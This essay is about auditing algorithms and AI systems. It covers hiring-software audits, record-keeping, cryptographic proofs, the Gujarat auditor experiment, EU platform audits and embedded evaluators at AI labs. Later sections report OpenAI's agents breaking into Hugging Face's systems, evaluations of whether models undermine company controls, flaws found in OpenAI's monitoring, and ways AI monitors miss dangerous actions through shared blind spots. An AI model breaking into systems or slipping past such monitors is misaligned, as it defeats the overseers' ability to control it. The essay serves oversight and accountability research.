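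Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how an organisation built and uses a system, such as its documents and internal test results. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows how much an auditor can learn from such information, and how much remains unknown when nobody has kept it. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing firm Eticas, examined Barcelona Activa, a city agency that uses search software called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

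The audit followed candidates through seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst then runs a search, and TalentClue returns the matching profiles. The analyst chooses a shortlist from these, and the employer interviews people and decides whom to hire.

Overall, the results looked fair. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor who checked only these overall figures would probably have passed the agency.

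The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by type. For full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men. Women were as likely as men to be shortlisted for the lowest-paid jobs, but the ratio was 0.79 for jobs paying 15,000 to 24,000 euros a year. The vacancies matched with women also paid an average of 1,147 euros a year less. The gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors, so women's choice of sector can't fully explain it.

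Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the agency had failed to reach them, analysts or employers had excluded them, or somebody had deleted their records before the audit.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates at the agency fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Audits in those two years could therefore have reached opposite conclusions. For this reason, Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring in addition to periodic audits.

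The statistical tests treat each pairing as separate evidence, even though one person may appear in dozens of them, so the findings probably seem more certain than they are. Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if no real differences exist. The main gender gaps passed a much stricter threshold, so they are unlikely to be false alarms of this kind.

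The findings on country of origin are best set aside because the figures are inconsistent. The audit reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of non-EU candidates to employers, but 0.077% of the 242 candidates it counts in that group is less than one person.

Galdón-Clavell is careful not to say what caused the gaps. The agency had no data on candidates' qualifications, and TalentClue's maker did not reveal how its matching worked. An auditor could partly overcome that secrecy by testing the software with invented profiles.

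TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record when they used these filters. If an analyst excluded everyone over 50 from a search in 2019, no later test can reveal it.

### The records an audit needs

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call a decision process reviewable if the organisation keeps the records that others need to assess it. The idea comes from English administrative law. A judge reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and stayed within the law, rather than whether the decision was the best one. Judges can't observe an official's thoughts, so they rely on evidence of how the official reached the decision. Cobbe and colleagues think reviewers could assess much of an automated decision in the same way, without understanding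 the model.

Records are often missing because nobody realised they would matter. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity" and add it to the secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity that Burrell described. They divide the life of a decision system into four stages, each needing its own records.

| Stage | Records to keep | What an auditor of Ruth's city could check |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, risk assessments, the contract with the supplier | Whether the city may test the tool, and how many errors it was willing to accept |
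| Model building | Where the past cases came from, changes to the data, test results | Whether officials had labelled typing errors as false statements |
| Decision-making | The data entered, the software version, the score, what the official saw and did, what happened next | Whether the income on the paper form matched the figure on the computer |
| Investigation | Earlier audits, what they found, what the organisation did about it | Whether the city already knew about errors like this one |

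An auditor needs records of what happened, because practice often differs from the manual. A city's manual may require officials to compare every claim with the tax record, while the computer's log shows that they usually refuse high-scoring claims within 20 seconds.

Keeping every record costs money, creates a store of sensitive information that someone could steal or misuse, and can bury the important facts. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to work out who may need to hold them to account, and then keep the records those people could use. But an organisation that chooses which records to keep may leave out the embarrassing ones, so it would be safer for the law to set a minimum.

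The United States may be moving in the opposite direction. A separate, earlier-stage EEOC proposal would drop the requirement in its guidelines to keep data for analysing hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. According to the National Law Review, this and another pending proposal could together remove the main federal requirement to collect such data about applicants. Without the data, an auditor might be unable to calculate even the ratio of 0.70.

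### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

An organisation's own records are weak evidence if it can rewrite them. Kroll and colleagues explain how cryptography can reveal later changes to those records, and how it can show that an agency applied the same rule to everyone without disclosing the rule.

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The city takes the file that contains its scoring rule, adds a long random key, and puts both through a public mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, which the city publishes. Nobody can work out the rule from the string. But if the city later reveals the file and the key, anyone can run the function and check that it produces the same string. The city can't swap in a different rule, because finding another file and key that produce the same string would take an impossible amount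 of computing.

The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ without telling him which is red. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so 20 correct answers should convince him that the balls differ, and he still won't know which is red.

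Proofs about software use random challenges in a similar way. The city's computer turns the whole calculation into equations, and the proof tests them at random points, where a false result would almost certainly fail. Random numbers mixed into the answers hide the rule and the applicant's data.

Ruth's city could combine the two tools as follows:

1. Before anyone applies, the city publishes commitment A, which contains its scoring rule.
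2. When it processes Ruth's claim, it publishes commitment B, which contains her data, and commitment C, which contains her score.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the data in B gives the score in C.
4. Anyone can check this proof, and can check that every other applicant's proof refers to the same A.
5. If Ruth goes to court, a judge can order the city to open the commitments and can confirm that their contents match what it published.

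This would stop the city from inventing a harsher rule for one person after seeing her application. It would also let an auditor confirm that the city went on to use the version she tested. That is a real concern, since Kroll and colleagues describe American election officials using updated voting software in place of the certified version.

Decisions that involve chance need an extra precaution. The US government offers 50,000 visas a year through a lottery, and even if it published the code, an official could run the draw many times and keep the list she liked best. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the agency running the lottery commit to a secret random number in advance and later combine it with numbers from outsiders. Anyone checking the draw could then repeat it exactly, and no single party could have controlled the result.

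*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to court-approved surveillance, where telling the target would ruin the investigation. Judges, police and companies would publish cryptographic commitments to their actions and prove they had behaved consistently, without revealing whom they were watching.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proofs, though checking them can be quick. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a system for proving facts about how developers trained a model, but it worked only for logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods. *FairZK* (2025) proves facts about finished models and can handle much larger ones. It produced a proof that a model with 47 million weights met a fairness measure in 343 seconds, and it was between 3.1 and 1,789 times faster than earlier approaches. It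 is faster because it calculates fairness from the weights and some summary information about the inputs, without having to prove what the model did in thousands of separate cases. Six minutes is practical for a benefits score, but the largest language models have thousands of times as many weights.

Even a free and instant proof would not show that the rule was fair. If the city's secret rule added 40 points for everyone born abroad, every proof would still pass. Kroll and colleagues accept this, noting that software can perfectly match a specification that is unlawful or bad policy. The city could also prove a particular property of the rule, such as that changing an applicant's sex would never change the score. But the rule could still penalise part-time work, which is more common among women.

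Someone also has to decide which property counts as fairness. Cobbe and colleagues describe a dispute over an American tool for predicting reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that among defendants with the same score, Black and white people reoffended at about the same rate. When the two groups' overall rates of reoffending differ, an imperfect tool generally can't be fair in both senses, so its owner could prove that it is fair in one sense and say nothing about the other.

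The proof also doesn't check whether the data are correct. In Ruth's case, it would correctly confirm that an income of 260 euros leads to a score of 87, even though the income figure is wrong. It would help her only if the city also gave her the key to commitment B, so that she could see that figure. Australia's Robodebt scheme could have passed this kind of check hundreds of thousands of times, because its software used the same formula to average people's earnings in every case.

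## Who keeps the auditors honest?

Even a well-designed test is no use if the auditor softens the result, and auditors often have a reason to. Suppose Ruth Dacey's city gets quotes from three firms to audit its scoring software and pays one of them 30,000 euros. The firm would like the job again next year, but reporting that the software wrongly refuses one claim in ten would embarrass the people who decide whether to rehire it. Even without bribes, firms known for gentle reports will over time get more work than firms known for harsh ones.

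The same conflict of interest exists wherever a company chooses and pays its own inspector, as most do for their accounts and credit ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

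### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues also ran a rare experiment in removing the conflict of interest. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have an annual environmental audit. Normally a factory hires a private firm, which visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

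The rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its certificate for filing false reports. Still, neither the regulator nor the factories nor the auditors trusted the results. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

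The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each factory, which had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. These visits are called back-checks. The colleges never audited factories of this class, so they had no business to win from them.
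4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also arranged back-checks at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported 93% of factories within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59% of factories above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 84.5% of readings within the limits, compared with 55.7% in the back-checks. On this measure, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance. Pollution changes from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of false reporting, but honest readings would not have bunched so closely under the limit.

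Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). These firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the new system didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

The factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings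 reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Honest reports would probably have changed little if the regulator had ignored them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of these factories.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which parts of the new system mattered, because every factory under it got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. They expect back-checks to do little if a factory can still reward a lenient auditor with more work, and random assignment to do little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. They also have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The pollution auditors reported at these factories jumped just as the bonus began, though other things could have changed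 at the same time.

The bonus can't be the whole explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit. The best rate of pay was only 17,500 rupees higher than the worst, so an auditor who cared only about that year's income would have done better to invent the readings and accept the lowest rate. Auditors presumably also feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme now that someone could show they had cheated.

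A back-check gives an auditor much the same reason to pay attention as Rahman's planted cases, but nobody has to plant an error or know the right answer in advance. The back-checker only has to measure the same thing again soon afterwards.

### From chimneys to software

Algorithm audits are in one respect easier to back-check than audits of chimney emissions, because the weather can't explain a difference between the first auditor's results and the second's. A second auditor who has the same hiring records can recalculate an impact ratio of 0.70 and should get exactly 0.70. She can also run the same invented applications through the same version of the software.

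But Gujarat's auditors had to measure listed pollutants and compare them with legal limits. In an algorithm audit, the auditor or the client often decides what to measure, which groups to compare and what result counts as a pass. If the city asks only whether its software treats men and women equally, the auditor can answer honestly and a back-check can confirm every figure, but nobody will learn that typing errors are causing wrongful refusals.

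*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a favourable test result that diverted attention from a more serious problem. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised that it was completely accurate for every demographic group under a civil liberties organisation's test. But the lawsuits against it were largely about how it had collected people's photographs, which no accuracy test could settle.

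The Gujarat result is therefore good evidence about auditors who misreport their measurements, but much weaker evidence about auditors who measure the wrong thing. Duflo and colleagues warn that it may not apply to other sectors. Independent auditors may still measure the wrong thing. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public body, regularly tested facial recognition software for years without comparing results across demographic groups. After an outside audit called *Gender Shades* drew attention to the issue, the institute found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

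Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields. Nearly all had specific standards for what auditors should check, and all gave auditors some access to confidential records or premises. Outside auditors of AI often have neither standards nor access. Raji and colleagues also complain that much of the policy on AI audits is based on the assumption that companies will audit themselves or hire an auditor. They cite HireVue, a hiring-software company that paid a consultancy for an audit, to show that a client who controls publication can distort even an outsider's work.

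In a companion study, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithm auditing. They recommended that laws require independent audits against clearly defined standards, make organisations disclose the main findings, and involve the people a system is most likely to harm. They also wanted a formal way to evaluate auditors, perhaps including accreditation.

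### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines, among other things, how the company assesses and reduces the risks that its recommendation algorithms create.

The Act leaves auditor selection and pay much as they were in Gujarat before the experiment. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the platform other services on the same matters in the year before or after the audit. But the same firm can audit a platform for ten years in a row. Gujarat's limit was three years, and false reporting was still widespread.

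The Act is stronger on access, because the platform must let auditors see the data and enter the premises they need, and must answer their questions. It is also fairly strong on publication. The auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the platform must publish the report, though it can remove confidential information. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform must respond to the recommendations within a month and justify any it rejects.

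The standards are the weakest part of platform audits. Auditors in Gujarat could measure whether a factory exceeded 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. The Digital Services Act, however, requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as those to elections and mental health, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a platform has done so. An auditor who wants to please the client can easily do so without writing anything false.

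Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann, in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), expect traditional audit firms to shape how algorithmic audits develop. They worry that the firms will reduce difficult questions about a platform's effects on society to standard procedures that they can repeat cheaply for many clients. Subcontracting and tight deadlines could make this worse. The concern seems reasonable, although large firms also have reputations to protect. A small specialist that depends on one platform for half its income might be even less willing to upset it.

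No independent party has to repeat any part of the auditor's work, but the European Commission can investigate a platform itself and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. These investigations could serve as a rough check on auditors if the Commission compared its findings with the auditor's opinion on the same duty and published the differences. A firm that had repeatedly approved what the Commission later found unlawful would then face questions about its audits.

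### Evaluators inside AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have recently begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Before this, evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. They often had limited access, information and time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and would benefit from more of this work, but the argument is sound.

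Outsiders also must rely heavily on what a company tells them. Early in 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to a review by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic based this mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. A reviewer based in the company's offices could ask other employees, or watch how they use the model.

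On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get roughly the same access as an employee. They have company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, says that Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

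METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR (2025) had already done this for an earlier Anthropic report and judged the removals justified on balance.

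UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with only METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair about access but overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for an authority that can penalise the bank, and the bank does not choose them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

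### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task and different terms.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests it made and the outcomes. It says its access is not comparable to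 an employee's.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious fault in one, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public. This is a large exception, because risks from internal models are a main reason for having evaluators inside the company.

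Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

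METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the task is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations, will help monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for that work. Goodfire's role therefore seems closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

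The table compares the two clearest arrangements at AI companies with the Gujarat experiment and the EU's audits.

| | Gujarat's new system | Digital Services Act | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Researchers, by lot | The platform | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a flat rate | The platform | Anthropic lists financial independence as a condition for evaluators | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
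| Access | Fixed measuring points | Relevant data and premises | Close to an employee's, with three exceptions | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Standard | A legal limit for each pollutant | Broad legal duties | None settled | None settled |
| Publication | Report goes to the regulator | Platform publishes, minus confidential information | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow removals | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can request removals; nothing on internal-only models |
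| Back-checks | 20% of readings | None required | None announced | None in the published terms |

Critics have focused on whom OpenAI's assessors can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo learns. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

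According to thezvi, three safety researchers closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident similarly complain that these conditions make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. OpenAI had recently fired the three researchers and had accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside safety project. Whether or not the accusation was fair, it may make other employees reluctant to speak.

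OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Companies also worry, legitimately, that evaluators could take commercial secrets to rivals. But keeping a model's design secret doesn't obviously require a company to choose whom assessors speak to, since Anthropic addresses the same worry by listing the subjects its staff can't discuss.

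Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors examine. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine isn't neutral. The article is right about OpenAI's control over access, but its headline overstates the problem. Assessors who can publish an unfavourable finding and report each refusal of access have more independence than Gujarat's old auditors had in practice.

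The right to report refusals may be the most useful part of the OpenAI agreements. It makes withholding a document embarrassing, even though the assessor still doesn't get to see it. But the right only works if assessors use it even when they hope to be invited back. Transluce, for example, already intends to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access.

Thezvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The four also mostly cover different questions, so they offer little of the protection Mishra found when several supervisors watch the same person. If only Transluce examines the company's tests for deception, nobody else can notice a mistake in its report.

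Auditors also have little time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disagreements. Six weeks or four months is far from continuous. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

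Anthropic's arrangement looks better on access and publication, and it has not obviously made METR timid. In early November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models by itself. One uncomfortable report is encouraging, but it isn't evidence of what METR will do when a finding threatens a product launch.

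### When is it reasonable for the company to pay?

Audits that a company pays for, or carries out itself, have advantages. Its own staff know where the records are and can often fix a fault the same week. Engineers may also be franker with a colleague than with someone writing for the public. And it seems fair that the organisation that profits from a system should pay to check it.

A pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026 shows both the benefits and the limits of outside review. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, found flaws in the company's safeguards. OpenAI says it has since fixed them, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, and the public received only a summary.

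A delay before publication can also be sensible. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for repairs before they publish. If an auditor has found a way to break into a system, publishing it immediately would mainly help attackers. But the delay needs a fixed limit, or the company can avoid publication by never finishing the repair.

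Raji and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about internal audits. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Google dismissed members of its AI ethics staff and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its plans. Internal teams may also concentrate on problems they can easily measure, or put customers' concerns ahead of other people's, as when a company that sells software to police forces listens to the police before the people they stop.

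Company-paid audits probably work best when the fault hurts the company itself. A lender loses money if its model approves people who can't repay, so it wants to know when that happens. Ruth's city saves money each time it wrongly refuses someone, so it won't welcome an auditor who discovers this. AI companies are somewhere in between. They don't want their agents to escape monitoring, but they may not want the public to learn of such a failure just before a new model goes on sale.

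### Changing who picks and who pays

Accreditation is the most familiar remedy. A public body would set minimum qualifications, license auditors and strike off those who cheat. This could address the problem of competence that Laux describes by keeping out people who don't understand statistics. The Gujarat experiment suggests that accreditation does much less about incentives, because every auditor in the experiment already had a certificate. A licence deters cheating only if someone is likely to discover the cheating and the regulator is willing to revoke the licence.

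Strict accreditation could also exclude useful critics. Raji and colleagues point out that some of the most important discoveries about biased software came from journalists, academics and campaign groups. It is reasonable to let only licensed firms produce the official audit, but barring everyone else from testing a system would be a mistake.

Having a regulator assign the auditor deals with the conflict more directly. The city would still have to accept an audit, but the regulator would choose the firm at random from a list of qualified ones. The firm could then be as harsh as the facts required without losing next year's work. For advanced AI, however, the list would be very short. METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's highest tier and is also one of OpenAI's four, so a random draw might keep selecting the same evaluator. For now, it might be more practical to let the company propose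 an evaluator, require a regulator's consent, and forbid the company to dismiss the evaluator before the work is finished.

A regulator that promoted a benefits system might also choose an auditor who won't find much wrong with it. Drawing names at random makes it harder to favor a lenient auditor than letting an official pick, which is a reason to keep the lottery even when the regulator seems trustworthy.

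Assignment works better with a pooled fee. If 40 cities use scoring software and a proper audit costs 15,000 euros, the audits cost 600,000 euros in total. Back-checks that repeat a fifth of the work at the same price add 120,000, so each city would pay 18,000 euros into the fund. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how willingly factories would have paid such a charge. It also doesn't show whether the system would have stayed honest for longer than two years, as factories and auditors had more time to work out how to cheat.

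The back-checkers need to be independent of the auditors too. The engineering colleges in Gujarat worked in a different part of the market, so they had little reason to protect the private audit firms. A university or a national statistics office could back-check algorithm audits. It could recalculate a sample of the published figures and check whether the auditor had left out an obvious question, which recalculation alone would miss.

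Even if a fund pays the auditor, someone still has to decide what the auditor should look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims explicitly and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. A specific claim, such as that monitoring covers every agent in the company, is easier to test than a general claim that a system is safe, and another evaluator can repeat the test. But the developer mustn't be the only one who chooses the claims, or it will pick those it expects to pass.

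Outside researchers avoid the conflict because they have no client. But they usually lack inside access, and a company can make even outside testing difficult. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertising, and said the researchers had violated its privacy rules. Under the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request data from very large platforms, and the platforms must also let eligible researchers use public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, 120 million euros for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

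Before the Act was final, Raji and colleagues objected that it reserved this access for academics, which leaves out many journalists. Legal immunity for good-faith testing would help a wider group. A reporter, for example, could submit invented applications to a lender without fear of being sued for breaking the website's terms. The law would still need to protect other people's data and stop anyone from passing off an ordinary break-in as research.

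## Can one AI system oversee another?

Even assessors who work inside an AI company can read only a small part of what its software produces. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's agents do some of its own programming, and that another AI system checked tens of millions of their runs over five months. At five minutes per run, checking ten million runs would take more than 1,000 people working full-time for five months.

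Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, proposed "AI guardians", programs that check whether other programs stay within the law and their designers' instructions. They argued that people couldn't do this alone because some systems keep learning after launch and may drift from their original instructions. These systems are also opaque and make many choices without asking anyone. In *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis concluded that unassisted auditors, inspectors and police can't ensure that such systems obey the law.

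One proposal describes several kinds of AI guardian. An interrogator would find out why one manufacturer's drones kept crashing. A monitor would travel in a self-driving car and stop it from learning to speed by copying other drivers. An enforcer would warn a military contractor about its weak computer security and, if the contractor did nothing, alert its clients.

The Etzionis didn't think a guardian had to be cleverer than the system it watched. They compared it to a circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the wiring it protects. But a breaker only has to detect excess current, and a wrongful refusal of benefits produces no such signal.

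They also asked who would guard the guardians, and answered that people should have the final say and every system should have an off switch. This answer is in tension with their reasons for wanting guardians. If nobody can follow what a system is doing, it is hard to see how anyone would know that its guardian had missed something.

### What AI overseers do now

Most AI overseers today are language models. A company gives the model some output and instructions for judging it, and gets back a grade, a preference or a warning. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use these judges to compare models, to score answers during training and to filter AI-written training data. Newer judges run explicit checks before giving a verdict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lists continuous monitoring as a use, and says that most users treat the verdicts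 as correct or apply only rough corrections, even though the judges make systematic errors.

OpenAI's monitor reads each run within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity, and alerts staff. In five months, it gave no real run the highest severity. Either nothing that serious happened or the monitor missed it, and no one can determine which from the number of alerts.

Other AI overseers act before harm is done. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user's permission before running most commands, and users agreed 93% of the time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that can now decide instead of the user. It receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

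Anthropic also compared this check with people in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For each of 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the AI check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

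Anthropic designed the test and sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. I doubt these faults explain such a large gap. I find it more surprising that people added so little to the AI check, catching only six of the 116 commands it missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the AI alone.

### Three monitors, or one monitor three times

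Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5,000 wrong. A monitor that misses 10% of the errors leaves 500 undetected. If a second monitor also misses 10%, independently of the first, it leaves 50, and a third like it leaves 5.

Suppose the monitor shares the system's blind spots, perhaps because both companies trained their models on much the same text, and so misses 2,500 of the 5,000 errors. Adding two more copies of the monitor won't reduce that number, because all three will approve the same errors.

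Real monitors fall somewhere between these cases. If two monitors each miss a share p of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then both miss a share of

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two monitors each miss 10% of 5,000 errors and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same 1%, or 50 errors. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, or 275 errors, so the second monitor catches fewer than half of the 500 errors the first one missed.

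Adding independent monitors also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of the 95,000 correct decisions, one monitor raises 950 false alarms and three raise about 2,800. The city could act only when at least two of the three flag a decision, which would cut the false alarms to about 28 but miss 140 errors instead of 5.

Anthropic faced a similar choice with a single monitor. The monitor's quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands. Adding a slower second check of whatever it flagged cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

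### How alike are the mistakes?

An AI judge tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models grade the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. A weaker link remained after the researchers adjusted for each model's actual accuracy.

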